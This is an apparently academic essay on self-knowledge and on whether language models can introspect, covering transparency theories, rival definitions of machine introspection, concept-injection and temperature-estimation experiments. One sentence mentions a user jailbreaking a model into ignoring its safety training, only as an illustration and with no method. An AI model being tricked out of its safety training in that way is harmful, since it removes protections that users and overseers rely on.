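Transparency accounts start from a remark by Gareth Evans, which the review essay *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) quotes. When asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war, Evans considers the same facts, such as those about armies and treaties, as he would if asked whether there will be one. To find out whether he believes that p, he uses "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p", without examining his own mind.

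But even if he concludes that there will be a war, he still has to get from there to "I believe that there will be a war". Byrne says he infers the second from the first. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* gives Byrne's rule as "If p, believe that you believe that p."

This looks like a terrible inference. Countless things are true without my believing them, so the fact that p is hardly evidence that I believe it. Byrne's defence, in Byrne and Boyle, is that the rule verifies itself. Nobody can infer a conclusion from a premise without believing the premise, so anyone who reasons from p to "I believe that p" does believe that p, and the conclusion is true. (Byrne allows that one might lose the belief partway through, but the inference is so short that this hardly matters.)

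The rule works even if p is false and the person has no good reason to believe it. Byrne borrows an example from the philosopher Gallois, in which I believe that I will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told me so. The premise is baseless, but I can still correctly infer from it that I believe it. Similarly, a chatbot that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital could consider what the capital is, conclude that it is Sydney, and correctly report that it believes this.

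The rule is useless for other people's beliefs, since inferring that André believes that p from the premise that p will often lead to a mistake. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests language models with an item in which the user states a belief and then asks, "Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes even if p is false. A model that answered by judging whether p was true would get this wrong if it judged p false, although the same procedure would work well for its own beliefs.

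In Byrne's terms, transparency gives people both privileged access, because the rule is self-verifying, and peculiar access, because it works only in one's own case. It requires no special faculty, only the concept of belief and the abilities people already use to learn about the world.

Matthew Boyle objects that the step won't seem reasonable to the person taking it, since p doesn't generally imply that she believes it. Markos Valaris adds that a real inference should also work under a supposition. If I suppose that Sydney is the capital, I can infer that Parliament sits there, but I can't infer that I believe Sydney is the capital. Byrne still calls the result knowledge, arguing that beliefs formed this way could not easily have been false. Jordi Fernández avoids the problem by dropping the inference. On his version, seeing snow leads a person to believe both that it is snowing and that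 she believes it is snowing, without inferring either from the other.

Gertler (2011) raises a different objection in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*. She argues that asking whether p may make a person form an opinion, so the method can generate new beliefs when it was supposed to reveal existing ones. Byrne replies that people often just recall a fact. I don't weigh the evidence again to tell whether I believe that Obama was born in Hawaii. That seems right, and a belief formed a second ago is still a belief. But a person can't use the method to find out whether she already held the opinion before anyone asked. Telling her not to draw new conclusions wouldn't help, because she would need to know which conclusions she had already drawn. The students who answered questions about tuition fees may have had this problem.

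Transparency is also much harder to apply to mental states other than belief. Alvin Goldman gives the example of someone asked whether she hopes a team won yesterday. Considering whether it did win will not tell her. Nor is there an obvious question about the world that she could answer to find out what she is imagining or what she was just thinking about. Byrne extends the account to all of them, but many critics doubt that this works.

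### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran builds a different theory on Evans's remark. He thinks the question "Do I believe that p?" is fundamentally a request to make up my mind, and that I answer it by weighing the reasons for and against p. According to Moran, anyone who reasons has to assume that her beliefs follow her assessment of the reasons, and this entitles her to treat her verdict on p as what she believes.

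Parrott (2017) draws on Moran in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* to illustrate what is missing when people know their beliefs only from outside. A man notices that he checks his locks far more often than he did anywhere else he has lived, and that he walks home fast, glancing over his shoulder. This is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it *is* unsafe. If he knew of his belief only in this way, he would be treating it like a stranger's, as something his own view of the reasons might not affect.

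Byrne thinks that Moran has generalised from too few examples, since people often recall what they believe without deliberating. Boyle replies that making up one's mind is a kind of self-knowledge that any creature capable of self-knowledge must have, so every complete theory has to include it. A problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about theories of this type seems more serious to me. Knowledge normally depends on the thing known. I know where my dog is only if my belief about his location depends on where he is. Moran explains people's control over their beliefs, and that control can fail. The man might study the crime figures, sincerely announce that he believes the neighbourhood is safe, and keep checking his locks.

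Byrne's and Moran's theories would lead us to expect different behavior from a machine. A system that followed Byrne's rule would need only the ability to answer factual questions and a way to turn the answers into statements about itself. Its answers to "Is Canberra the capital?" and "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital?" should change together, however researchers altered it. A system of Moran's kind would also have to act on its verdicts. If a user gave it convincing evidence that Australia had moved its capital to Perth, it should change its report and also send its next letter for the Australian parliament to Perth.

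People often say "I believe" without describing their minds, which complicates any such test. Someone who can't find her keys and says "I believe they're in my office" is making a cautious statement about the keys. A chatbot's "I believe that Canberra is the capital" may likewise be a hedged claim about Australia rather than a self-report.

### Could a rational creature be blind to its own beliefs?

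In *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, which first appeared in 1994, Sydney Shoemaker (2010) argues against the idea that self-knowledge resembles perception. He also distances himself from the Cartesian view that the mind is transparent to itself. On what he calls the broad perceptual model, mental states cause our beliefs about them and would exist whether or not we could know about them, just as trees would exist if nobody could see.

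Shoemaker argues that if this model were correct, a creature could be "self-blind". It would be as intelligent and rational as an ordinary person and would understand what beliefs are, but it could learn about its own beliefs only as an outsider would. He uses the example of a man named George to argue that we can't imagine such a creature.

Suppose George has excellent evidence that it is raining, but his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. He would then seem to have good grounds for saying, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence may well be true but that nobody can sensibly assert it. Since George is rational, he will see this and avoid saying it. He also understands the word "believe", so if asked whether he believes that it is raining, he will say yes whenever he would say that it is raining. He will even say "I believe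 the keys are in my office" when he wants to be cautious. George therefore reports his beliefs in just the circumstances in which anyone else would. Shoemaker concludes that George isn't self-blind, because nothing could reveal that he was.

Shoemaker holds that, for a rational creature with the concept of belief, believing that p already amounts to believing that one believes it. Boyle goes further and says that the two beliefs are aspects of a single state.

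The argument is clever, but I doubt that it shows this much. George answers questions about his beliefs by considering the world, which is Evans's method. So perhaps he gets self-knowledge by transparency, and his beliefs are still distinct from his knowledge of them. Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox*, defends inner sense along related lines. She argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness, and that he overlooks third-person evidence that a self-blind person could use to avoid Moore's absurd sentences.

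Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but rejects Shoemaker's conclusion. A certain kind of thing may never have one property without another, even though the two properties are distinct. Rationality might require direct access to one's beliefs, in which case a self-blind person like George would be impossible because of what rationality is, and this would show nothing about what beliefs are. University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) illustrates the logical point with the claim that, necessarily, every human who is short-lived by our standards dies before the age of 120. This follows from what "short-lived" means, and doesn't show that dying before 120 is part of being human.

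Constitutive theories also have to account for mistakes, such as Kate's false belief that she distrusts her mother. Shoemaker can allow for some mistakes because he denies only that a rational creature could lack direct access entirely. He accepts, for instance, that a wounded soldier may not notice his pain until the battle is over. But the more rationality the theory requires, the less clear it is that it applies to people, let alone to chatbots.

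If Shoemaker were right about some artificial system, engineers would find no monitor in it. If the system were sufficiently rational, understood what belief was and believed that Canberra was the capital, it would already believe that it believed this. Nobody could remove its self-knowledge and leave everything else intact. Anyone who did would have built George and refuted the constitutive view. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, since Parrott's explanation also predicts failure.

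*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models recognise that Moore's sentences are absurd, using sentences built from 200 propositions. For example, a speaker called Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model judges whether this makes sense. All the models except Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning switched on ranked these sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above contradictions. Their judgements depended on context as well as wording. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not vouching for it, models with reasoning on accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often. The same change affected acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points.

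However, the models don't seem to reach these judgments by reasoning about what a speaker must believe. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin could say if her evidence showed that something was true but she believed it was false. The models predicted that she would say it was false. Yet when they were given the Moorean sentence and asked what state Robin could be in, they included this same state. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. A chatbot might therefore avoid George's absurd remark because its training text discussed Moore's paradox. The experiment concerned Robin's beliefs, not the models' own, so it doesn't settle whether the constitutive view is true of machines. But it does make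 a model's correct handling of Moorean sentences poor evidence for that view.

### Three ways to say yes about Canberra

The chatbot from the beginning of this section could have answered yes by copying, with a monitor detecting the state that represents Canberra as the capital and turning it into "I believe that Canberra is the capital". It could instead have retrieved Australia's capital, as it would for a quiz, and said yes because the answer was Canberra. Or it could have read its earlier replies, found that it had told the user to visit Parliament House in Canberra "while you're in the capital", and inferred that it must believe Canberra is the capital.

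In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. When the temperature was set low, Gemini answered that it was probably "relatively low", because its recent responses had been consistent and contained little that was unexpected. When the temperature was set high, the same prompt didn't produce an accurate answer. Comșa and Shanahan count the successful estimate as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature caused the report through its effect on the text. But a user who had read the same responses could have made the same estimate.

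To test whether the chatbot reads its earlier replies to report what it believes, researchers could insert fake replies saying that Sydney is Australia's capital. If it does, it should now report believing that. A chatbot that copies or considers should still say Canberra, unless the fake replies change its belief about the capital. Researchers could also leave the conversation unchanged and alter the fact stored in the network, so that the chatbot answers Sydney in quizzes. It would then report Sydney if it copies or considers, but Canberra if it reads its earlier replies.

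Copying and considering are harder to tell apart, because both depend on the stored fact. Researchers could ask the chatbot about something it has probably never settled, such as whether it believes that Canberra is nearer to Sydney than to Melbourne. If the chatbot uses a monitor, the monitor would find nothing to copy, so the chatbot should report that it has no belief. A chatbot that considers the question would work out the distances and say yes. But a chatbot with a monitor might also work out the answer first and then copy it, so researchers would probably still have to look for a separate monitor inside the network.

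A chatbot that works out what it believes about Australia's capital by considering Canberra fits neither of the hypotheses with which the debate about AI usually starts. It uses only evidence about Australia and doesn't inspect itself. But an outsider can't find out what the chatbot believes in the same way. She can learn from an atlas which city is the capital, but that city is the one the chatbot believes to be the capital only if the chatbot is right. If it has mistakenly learned that the capital is Sydney, she will be wrong about its belief, while the chatbot will still be right about what it believes. A model that predicts its own behaviour by partly running the process that would produce it also has a method that works best in its own case and needs no internal monitor.

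Singh and colleagues group Byrne's theory with Carruthers's because both treat self-knowledge as indirect. That makes sense if the question is whether models inspect their hidden states, but it obscures the fact that an outsider could use Carruthers's method and not Byrne's. So evidence that a model has no mechanism for monitoring its hidden states would not show that it knows its beliefs only in the way an outsider does.

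However, transparency would not have helped Claude explain how it added 36 and 59. Claude could consider the sum again and get 95, or consider how people add and arrive at the schoolbook method, but it could not learn from facts about numbers what its own network had done.

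## What should count as introspection in a machine?

Suppose Claude reported, without having learned this from an outside source, that it added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Some researchers would call this introspection. Others would first ask whether an outsider could have found this out as easily, or whether anything in the network represented the calculation as Claude's own. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes how hard it is to define introspection in a way that clearly separates it from related abilities. The definition researchers choose affects which experiments they run and what they conclude.

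Five cases help to compare the definitions. In each of them the report is true.

- An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, looks at the thermometer and reports a fever.
- A model reads a sentence it has just written and judges whether its temperature (randomness) setting is high or low.
- A model states that it is a transformer, because its developer trained it to.
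- A researcher steers a model by adding a vector for "bread" to its activations, a method called concept injection. The model reports that it is thinking about bread.
- A rule built into a system prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector grows larger than some limit.

### Liberal definitions

Kammerer and Frankish (2023) offer the most liberal definition, which they intended to cover animals, aliens and machines. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, they count a process as introspection if a system uses it to represent "its own current mental states" and can use the resulting information for "online behavioural control", which means regulating what it is doing now. For example, a woman who notices that she is itching to start an argument can leave the room. Her noticing counts as introspection even if she stays, because the information only needs to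 be available for such uses. The system also doesn't have to represent its mental states *as* mental. It could sort them into "this type" and "that type" without having any concept of a mind.

Kammerer and Frankish use the definition to map the ways a mind could learn about itself, whether or not humans use them. They imagine an engineer choosing a device to add to a creature that has perceptions, beliefs and desires but no introspection. The device could get its information directly or indirectly. Its output could resemble a sensation or a belief, and the creature might or might not be able to modify how the device works. The map includes Nichols and Stich's monitor, Byrne's rule and Carruthers's mindreading faculty. It also includes a device that nobody has proposed for humans, which would monitor a creature's raised voice, its gestures and the frightened reactions of others, and make it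 see the colour red when it was angry. Machines might also introspect things that people can't, such as how much energy a thought uses or when they acquired a belief.

The philosopher Robert Long applied this framework to language models in 2023. As Comșa and Shanahan summarise his argument, Long assumed that chatbots' self-reports were unreliable because training rewards them for reproducing text faithfully rather than for describing themselves accurately. But models could already estimate their own uncertainty to some extent, which Long counted as a rudimentary form of introspection. He proposed training them to predict their own internal states. In a related proposal, Long and Ethan Perez suggested training models on checkable questions about themselves, in the hope that the skill would extend to questions about their consciousness or preferences. Comșa and Shanahan worry that this could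 produce a "mysterious" faculty whose causal links to internal states nobody could pinpoint.

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states or mechanisms, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They write "internal" where Kammerer and Frankish write "mental", to avoid implying consciousness. They call the definition "lightweight" because it doesn't require self-knowledge to be immediate, and they use it to sort what real chatbots say about themselves.

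Even this definition excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. A charitable reader could match some of the other steps, such as choosing a rhyme scheme, to something in the network. But Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini was almost certainly imitating what human writers say, so they don't count the description as introspection, although they do count the temperature estimate.

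### Doing better than an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, wanted a definition that they could test without examining a network's activations. On their definition, a model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2 does not report F, even though it has M1's training data and gets the same question.

The fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 fails this test, because M2 can work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails too, since a model is likely to have learned it from its fine-tuning data or its prompt. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" could pass or fail, depending on M1's training. If M1 received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, M2 could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. Without such feedback, M1's report might be introspective.

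The definition doesn't specify how M1 accesses the fact. Binder and colleagues suggest it might use self-simulation, in which a model predicts its own behaviour by partly running the process that would produce it. If asked whether it would continue a sequence with an even number, M1 could internally compute the number and then check whether it was even.

The condition on M2 is very demanding if read literally. A model's dispositions come from its training data, its architecture and some randomness in training. An M2 that had absorbed all of M1's training data might therefore share many of M1's dispositions, and report them correctly for that reason. Binder and colleagues instead gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour, which they assumed would be roughly as useful for the task as the full training data. Their experiments thus measure M1's advantage over one well-informed observer.

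Song and colleagues define introspection in AI as any process that yields information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process "with equal or lower computational cost" that a third party could use "without special knowledge of the situation". The clause about special knowledge presumably excludes an experimenter who knows a model's temperature because she set it. Computational cost means the amount of computation, so the speed of the third party's hardware doesn't matter.

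Suppose a model could read its temperature from its own internal configuration, while an outsider would need a probe that takes a lot of computation to find it. Song and colleagues would call this introspection. They are open to excluding very low-level states, though, because a shortcut to the value of a single neuron doesn't intuitively seem introspective.

### The route from state to words

Lindsey's definition concerns how a report comes about. A model demonstrates "introspective awareness" if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

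1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description causally depends on what it describes, so that a different state would have led to a correspondingly different description.
3. Internality: this causal influence doesn't run through text that the model has already produced.
4. Metacognitive representation: the description comes from an internal representation of the state as a state of the model, and doesn't simply translate the state into words.

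A model that recites that it is a transformer meets the accuracy criterion but not the grounding criterion. If a user jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safety training) and the model recognises this from its own odd replies, that recognition does not meet the internality criterion.

To explain metacognitive representation, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model would begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation would then make it choose "love" as the next word. The sentence would be true, but the model would have had no internal representation of what it was thinking about until it produced the word. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask whether the model notices any unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards "love" doesn't by itself push it towards "yes", so a model that answers correctly must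 have somehow registered that something unusual was there. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The report must show privileged access, meaning that it depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. It must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the model produces it using a second-order representation, for instance of the fact that an answer was a guess. They set this high standard because they are examining the strong claim that language models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states. They don't attribute this claim to Lindsey, who defines introspective awareness by what a model can do, but they think the phrase may lead readers to assume it.

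### Five cases under six definitions

| | Sleeper reads a thermometer | Model judges its temperature from its text | Model recites that it is a transformer | Model names an injected concept | Rule prints "altered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kammerer and Frankish | No: a fever is not a mental state | No: the setting is not a mental state | No: an architecture is not a mental state | Yes, if the planted state is mental | Only if the altered states are mental and the system can act on the signal |
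| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | Yes | No: the report comes from training | Yes | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | No: anyone can read a thermometer | No: M2 could judge the same text | No: M2 could learn it from the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, unless outsiders may read activations cheaply | The same, but the state may be too low-level |
| Lindsey | No: not internal | No: not internal | No: not grounded | Meets three criteria; only indirect evidence for the fourth | No: no metacognitive representation |
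| Singh and colleagues | No: the input gives it away | No: the input gives it away | No: no privileged access | Privileged access, but second-order computation unproven | No: no second-order computation |

Some of these verdicts are the researchers' own. Song and colleagues, for example, present the sleeper as a problem for the lightweight definition. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and a few are debatable. Comșa and Shanahan might exclude the sleeper because they also write that a report should rest on the model's internal activity when it makes the report, and the experimenter measured the fever earlier. But the model that judges its temperature also relies on a trace of something that happened earlier, so this reply could also exclude their own example.

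Comșa and Shanahan present that example as consistent with Kammerer and Frankish's definition, but it doesn't seem to fit. The temperature is a number that software applies after the network has computed its scores for the possible next words. Even on a generous view of what counts as mental in a machine, it is hard to see this number as one of the model's mental states. Replacing "mental" with "internal" in the definition avoids the question of consciousness, but the definition then also covers facts about a system that have little to do with its mind.

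The definitions also treat mistakes differently. Comșa and Shanahan, Binder and colleagues, and Lindsey all require the individual report to be true, so a model that misdescribed its state could not be introspecting on that occasion. Kammerer and Frankish allow for devices that radically mischaracterise the states they detect, and Song and colleagues require only that the process be comparatively reliable. Allowing for error fits ordinary usage better. When Kate mistakenly concludes that she distrusts her mother, we would say that she had introspected badly, or that she had let her therapist talk her into it. Which description is right depends on how she reached the conclusion, and we can't infer that from its being false. For an experimenter, though, requiring truth makes sense, because an isolated false report provides little evidence of any access.

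### An advantage or a channel?

Binder and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, measure how well a model knows itself, while Lindsey, like Singh and colleagues, focuses on how the model gets that knowledge. These approaches could disagree about a network with a real but noisy monitor of its own uncertainty. A simple statistical program that sees only the questions might predict the network's mistakes more accurately than the network does. The monitor's reports then wouldn't count as introspection for Song and colleagues, but they could still meet all four of Lindsey's criteria whenever they were true.

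In self-simulation, a model predicts its answers by partly computing them, and it may do better than any outsider with the same amount of compute. Singh and colleagues accept that this involves privileged access, but point out that it requires nothing second-order. The model computes an answer and identifies a property of it, as it would with any other arithmetic or text.

Under Song and colleagues' definition, a model could stop introspecting without changing in any way, if somebody invented a method of finding out the same thing from outside with less computation. This would be very strange if introspection were a faculty like sight. It makes more sense if the definition is meant for deciding whether asking the model is worthwhile, because that depends on the alternatives.

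### Does self-interpretation deserve the name?

Kammerer and Frankish deliberately count self-interpretation as introspection. Otherwise, if Carruthers is right about people, they would have to say that nobody introspects on their beliefs and decisions. They also worry that a richer definition would carry over assumptions about the human mind that may be false even of humans.

Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, argues that their definition of introspection is too broad to be useful. He invents "bistrospection", a process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. A person who looks up nearby restaurants on a phone is bistrospecting, and so are aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store. Nobody could learn much by studying all possible forms of bistrospection,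 because they have nothing interesting in common. Stoljar thinks the same is true of all the ways a system might represent its own mental states.

Kammerer and Frankish don't count a scientist who learns about her own mind from brain scans as introspecting, because with current technology the scans wouldn't usually supply information for online control. Stoljar finds this baffling, since their project is about possible minds, not current technology. He compares the case to Jonas Salk, who tested his polio vaccine on himself. Someone could likewise track their own unconscious mental states scientifically and act on the results. His objection seems right. If the thermometer in the sleeper's case were replaced with a fast brain scanner that displayed anxiety, a person who used it to calm down would satisfy the definition.

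Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* raises a related objection using the example of a smart heating system, which monitors the temperature of every room, adjusts the heating and sends updates to the owner's phone. Nobody thinks that this system introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that it has no mental states to monitor. But Zakharova argues that, on this view, connecting the same mechanism to a mind would make the mechanism introspective without changing how it works.

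Stoljar proposes that introspection should concern conscious mental states and use a distinctive process, one that differs from the perception and inference we use to learn about other people's conscious states. On this definition, mindreading applied to oneself is not introspection. Stoljar finds it curious that the same ability should count as introspection when a person applies it to herself but not when she applies it to someone else. He accepts that his definition makes it a substantive question whether anyone introspects, and that Ryle, for one, would have said no.

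Either restriction can be adopted without the other. If introspection were limited to conscious states, we could not settle whether language models introspect without first settling whether they are conscious. Requiring a distinctive process avoids this problem and suits the dispute about AI, because people who ask whether a chatbot introspects usually want to know whether it can learn about itself in a way that they cannot.

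For language models, the narrower usage seems better. A user who hears that a model has introspected will tend to give its report extra weight, which the report doesn't deserve if the model has merely reread its own sentence about elephants. Adopting this usage means accepting that people may introspect less than they think.

Before answering, many current models reason at length in text that the user may not see. A model's interpretation of this hidden reasoning is harder to classify than other self-interpretation, because the model uses the same method as an outsider but has evidence that the user lacks. Comșa and Shanahan compare such reasoning to an inner monologue and are willing to call the result introspection. Lindsey's internality criterion rules it out, because the hidden reasoning is still text that the model has produced. Song and colleagues consider a model that silently writes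 a sample and estimates its own temperature from it. They point out that a third party could prompt the model for a sample and estimate the temperature just as well. This answer works for temperature, which affects any sample, but it works less well for a plan that appeared only in one particular stretch of hidden reasoning. In that case, the model has more evidence than the user, but no more than a developer who can read the text.

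### Can anyone test for second-order representation?

Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat reliably bends as it warms, but calling it a representation of the temperature adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature. The rule that prints "altered" raises the same doubt, even though its output is about the system itself.

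The same doubt applies to Lindsey's yes-or-no question. A model that answers "yes" when a researcher has planted a thought may have represented the fact that it was having an unexpected thought. Or it may give the same answers because it contains something like the printing rule, in which an unusual pattern of activity directly raises the probability of "yes".

Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would make a second-order explanation more convincing. A feature that seems to represent "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example by hedging an answer when the feature is active. Researchers should also be able to separate what the feature supposedly represents from whatever triggers it. The printing rule would fail this last check, because it would print "altered"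 when an untouched vector happened to be large and print nothing when a researcher altered a vector without making it larger.

Researchers on animal minds have faced a similar problem. In some experiments, an animal can bet on its answer or decline to, and it does better if it declines when uncertain. Some animals do this, but Carruthers and others have explained their behaviour without assuming that they represent their own uncertainty. According to Singh and colleagues, progress ultimately required neural as well as behavioural evidence. In people, confidence and accuracy can go together without any self-monitoring, as when a clear picture makes a viewer both more confident and more likely to be right. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) suggests that methods developed for this problem could also help to separate introspective capacity in machines from first-order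 processes and from response biases, such as a habit of sounding sure.

The requirement can be tested because the rival explanations predict different things, but as with many claims about how a mind is organised, no single result would settle it. Researchers also have better access to a neural network than to a brain, since they can record every activation and repeat the experiment after changing one component.

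Criteria for machine introspection may be too strict. Singh and colleagues see no reason to credit a model with introspection if a feature-detecting circuit "not different in any significant way" from those behind its other behaviour explains the report. But the mechanism people use to monitor their own mental states presumably also consists of cells that respond to other cells. The criterion should be whether the circuit as a whole does a different job. A monitor also shouldn't have to reveal where a state came from. Singh and colleagues note that a genuine monitor could represent what a state was about without representing its origin, much as a person can notice a tune running through her head without knowing what started it.

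### Is there anyone to do the introspecting?

Philosophers also disagree about whether language models can introspect. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that these models may have genuine introspective abilities and could even surpass people at introspection. Zakharova thinks that current models do not introspect, however accurately they report their internal states, because introspection needs a subject that has those states and can know them as its own.

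Zakharova compares a chatbot's self-reports to the diary of a fictional character. The diary may be full of self-examination, but the character doesn't exist and so can't introspect, and the author isn't normally introspecting by writing it. A language model that plays a thoughtful assistant can likewise produce introspective-sounding text without any introspection.

The human author, at least, is one continuing person. Zakharova follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the impression of a continuing person behind a chatbot a "persistent interlocutor illusion". Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and different data centres may handle different steps. Derek Parfit thought that a person could persist without a deep self, through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires that have the right kind of cause. Zakharova argues that in a chatbot the steps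 are connected only by a record of the conversation, which works like an external notebook. She concludes that chatbots don't meet a necessary condition for introspection, because introspection takes time and no subject lasts long enough to do it.

Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this. They note that a model given the transcript of another model's conversation would continue as if it had taken part from the start. They therefore had Gemini write its text and judge its temperature within a single response, which they treat as one operation of a single entity.

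Zakharova acknowledges that some people would accept that a subject existing only for a single forward pass could introspect. A model asked whether it notices a planted thought can answer with the first token of its reply, which takes only one forward pass. If such brief subjects are possible, the lack of a lasting one is no objection to counting that answer as introspection. It is still an objection to counting reports about how the model reached a conclusion over several paragraphs.

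Besides the record of the conversation, the model's weights and earlier activations also connect one step to the next. The weights stay the same and contain whatever lasting beliefs and preferences the model has. Attention carries activations forward from earlier positions, and Lindsey found signs that some Claude models use these activations to judge whether they meant to produce a word. Zakharova could reply that many conversations share the same weights and that a computer can normally rebuild the earlier activations from the text, so neither clearly belongs to one continuing subject as a person's memories do. But this reply depends on how much continuity a subject needs, which Parfit's theory was supposed to make a matter of degree.

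Kammerer and Frankish suggest another response. They consider an argument, inspired by Kant, that a system has genuine mental states only if it can judge "these are my thoughts", which requires the concepts of self and thought. They reply that researchers could concede the word "mental", introduce a new term for states that work like mental states but don't require these concepts, and continue studying how systems represent them. The same reply can be made to Zakharova. Whether a model's report carries information about its internal states is a good question even if the report belongs to no subject. However, this reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether there is a subject, for example because they wonder whether it could suffer.

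### Someone's state, but whose?

Zakharova's other main objection would apply even to a short-lived subject. People can be wrong about what they feel, but when they introspect, they don't seem able to be wrong about *who* feels it. A man who notices his hunger in the usual way can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and Shoemaker regarded it as a mark of introspection. One explanation, which goes back to Evans, is that this kind of information could only be about the man himself, so he never has to identify its subject.

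A model that judges its temperature from a sentence about elephants has no such immunity. It would reason the same way if a user had pasted in another model's sentence, so it could correctly infer a high temperature but mistake it for its own. Zakharova gives the parallel case of a person who reads her own muddled paragraph and infers that she was anxious when she wrote it. The person would infer the same about a stranger who had written that paragraph.

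This is a good argument against calling the temperature estimate introspection, and it is consistent with most of the definitions in the table. But it depends on the evidence being public, so it doesn't apply to a model that names an injected concept. In that case, the text contains no sign of "bread", and the information reaches the report only through the model's own activations. Even if a researcher had copied the pattern from another instance of the model, the pattern would now be active in this one, and its report "I am thinking about bread" would still be true.

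An engineer could also wire a model so that it reported on another model's activations as if they were its own. Whether this possibility destroys immunity in ordinary cases depends on who was right in an old dispute between Evans and Shoemaker about people whose apparent memories came from someone else's past. Evans held that these would not be real memories, so their existence would not show that real memory is open to this kind of error. Shoemaker thought the possibility of such cases showed that memory involves identifying oneself and so is not immune. If Evans was right, a model's normal access to its own activations could be immune even though engineers could rewire it.

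This sort of immunity may be too easy to achieve, though. The rule that prints "my activations were altered" receives vectors from only one network, so its output is never about the wrong network. But Shoemaker thought introspection also required a concept of oneself and of the mental state in question, and a fixed connection between a network and a printing rule provides neither concept.

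## When is an apparent self-report only a reading of the visible text?

A chatbot's sampling temperature is a convenient thing to ask it about, because researchers can set it to any value they like and then check the answer. When the network has processed a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software then divides each score by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities with a function called softmax. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

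p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "Elephants are" and only three words could come next:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "large" (score 2) | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| "gentle" (score 1) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| "quivering" (score 0) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

At 0.5 the model would nearly always write "large". At 1.5 it would write something else almost half the time.

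The network computes the same three scores at every temperature setting, so the temperature can affect it only through the words it receives as input at the next step. The text is therefore the only evidence of the temperature that the model could have.

Even so, the model might be able to read this trace better than anyone else. "Quivering" is about nine times as likely at a temperature of 1.5 as at 0.5, so its appearance is good evidence of a high temperature, but only to someone who knows that the network gave the word a low score. The activations at the preceding position contain much of the information about that score, and attention can draw on them. A model that used this information could estimate its temperature more accurately than a reader who has only the sentence. But the model might instead judge by how odd the sentence sounds, as the reader does.

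### Elephants, unicorns and murlocs

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low" because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples to illustrate a concept, and note that Gemini was not always right.

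If Gemini was judging its temperature from the style of its text, asking a similar model for an odd sentence should make it report a high temperature even when the setting is low. Song and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with two GPT models and two Gemini models. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft), and either requested a factual or crazy sentence or left the style open, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about elephants.

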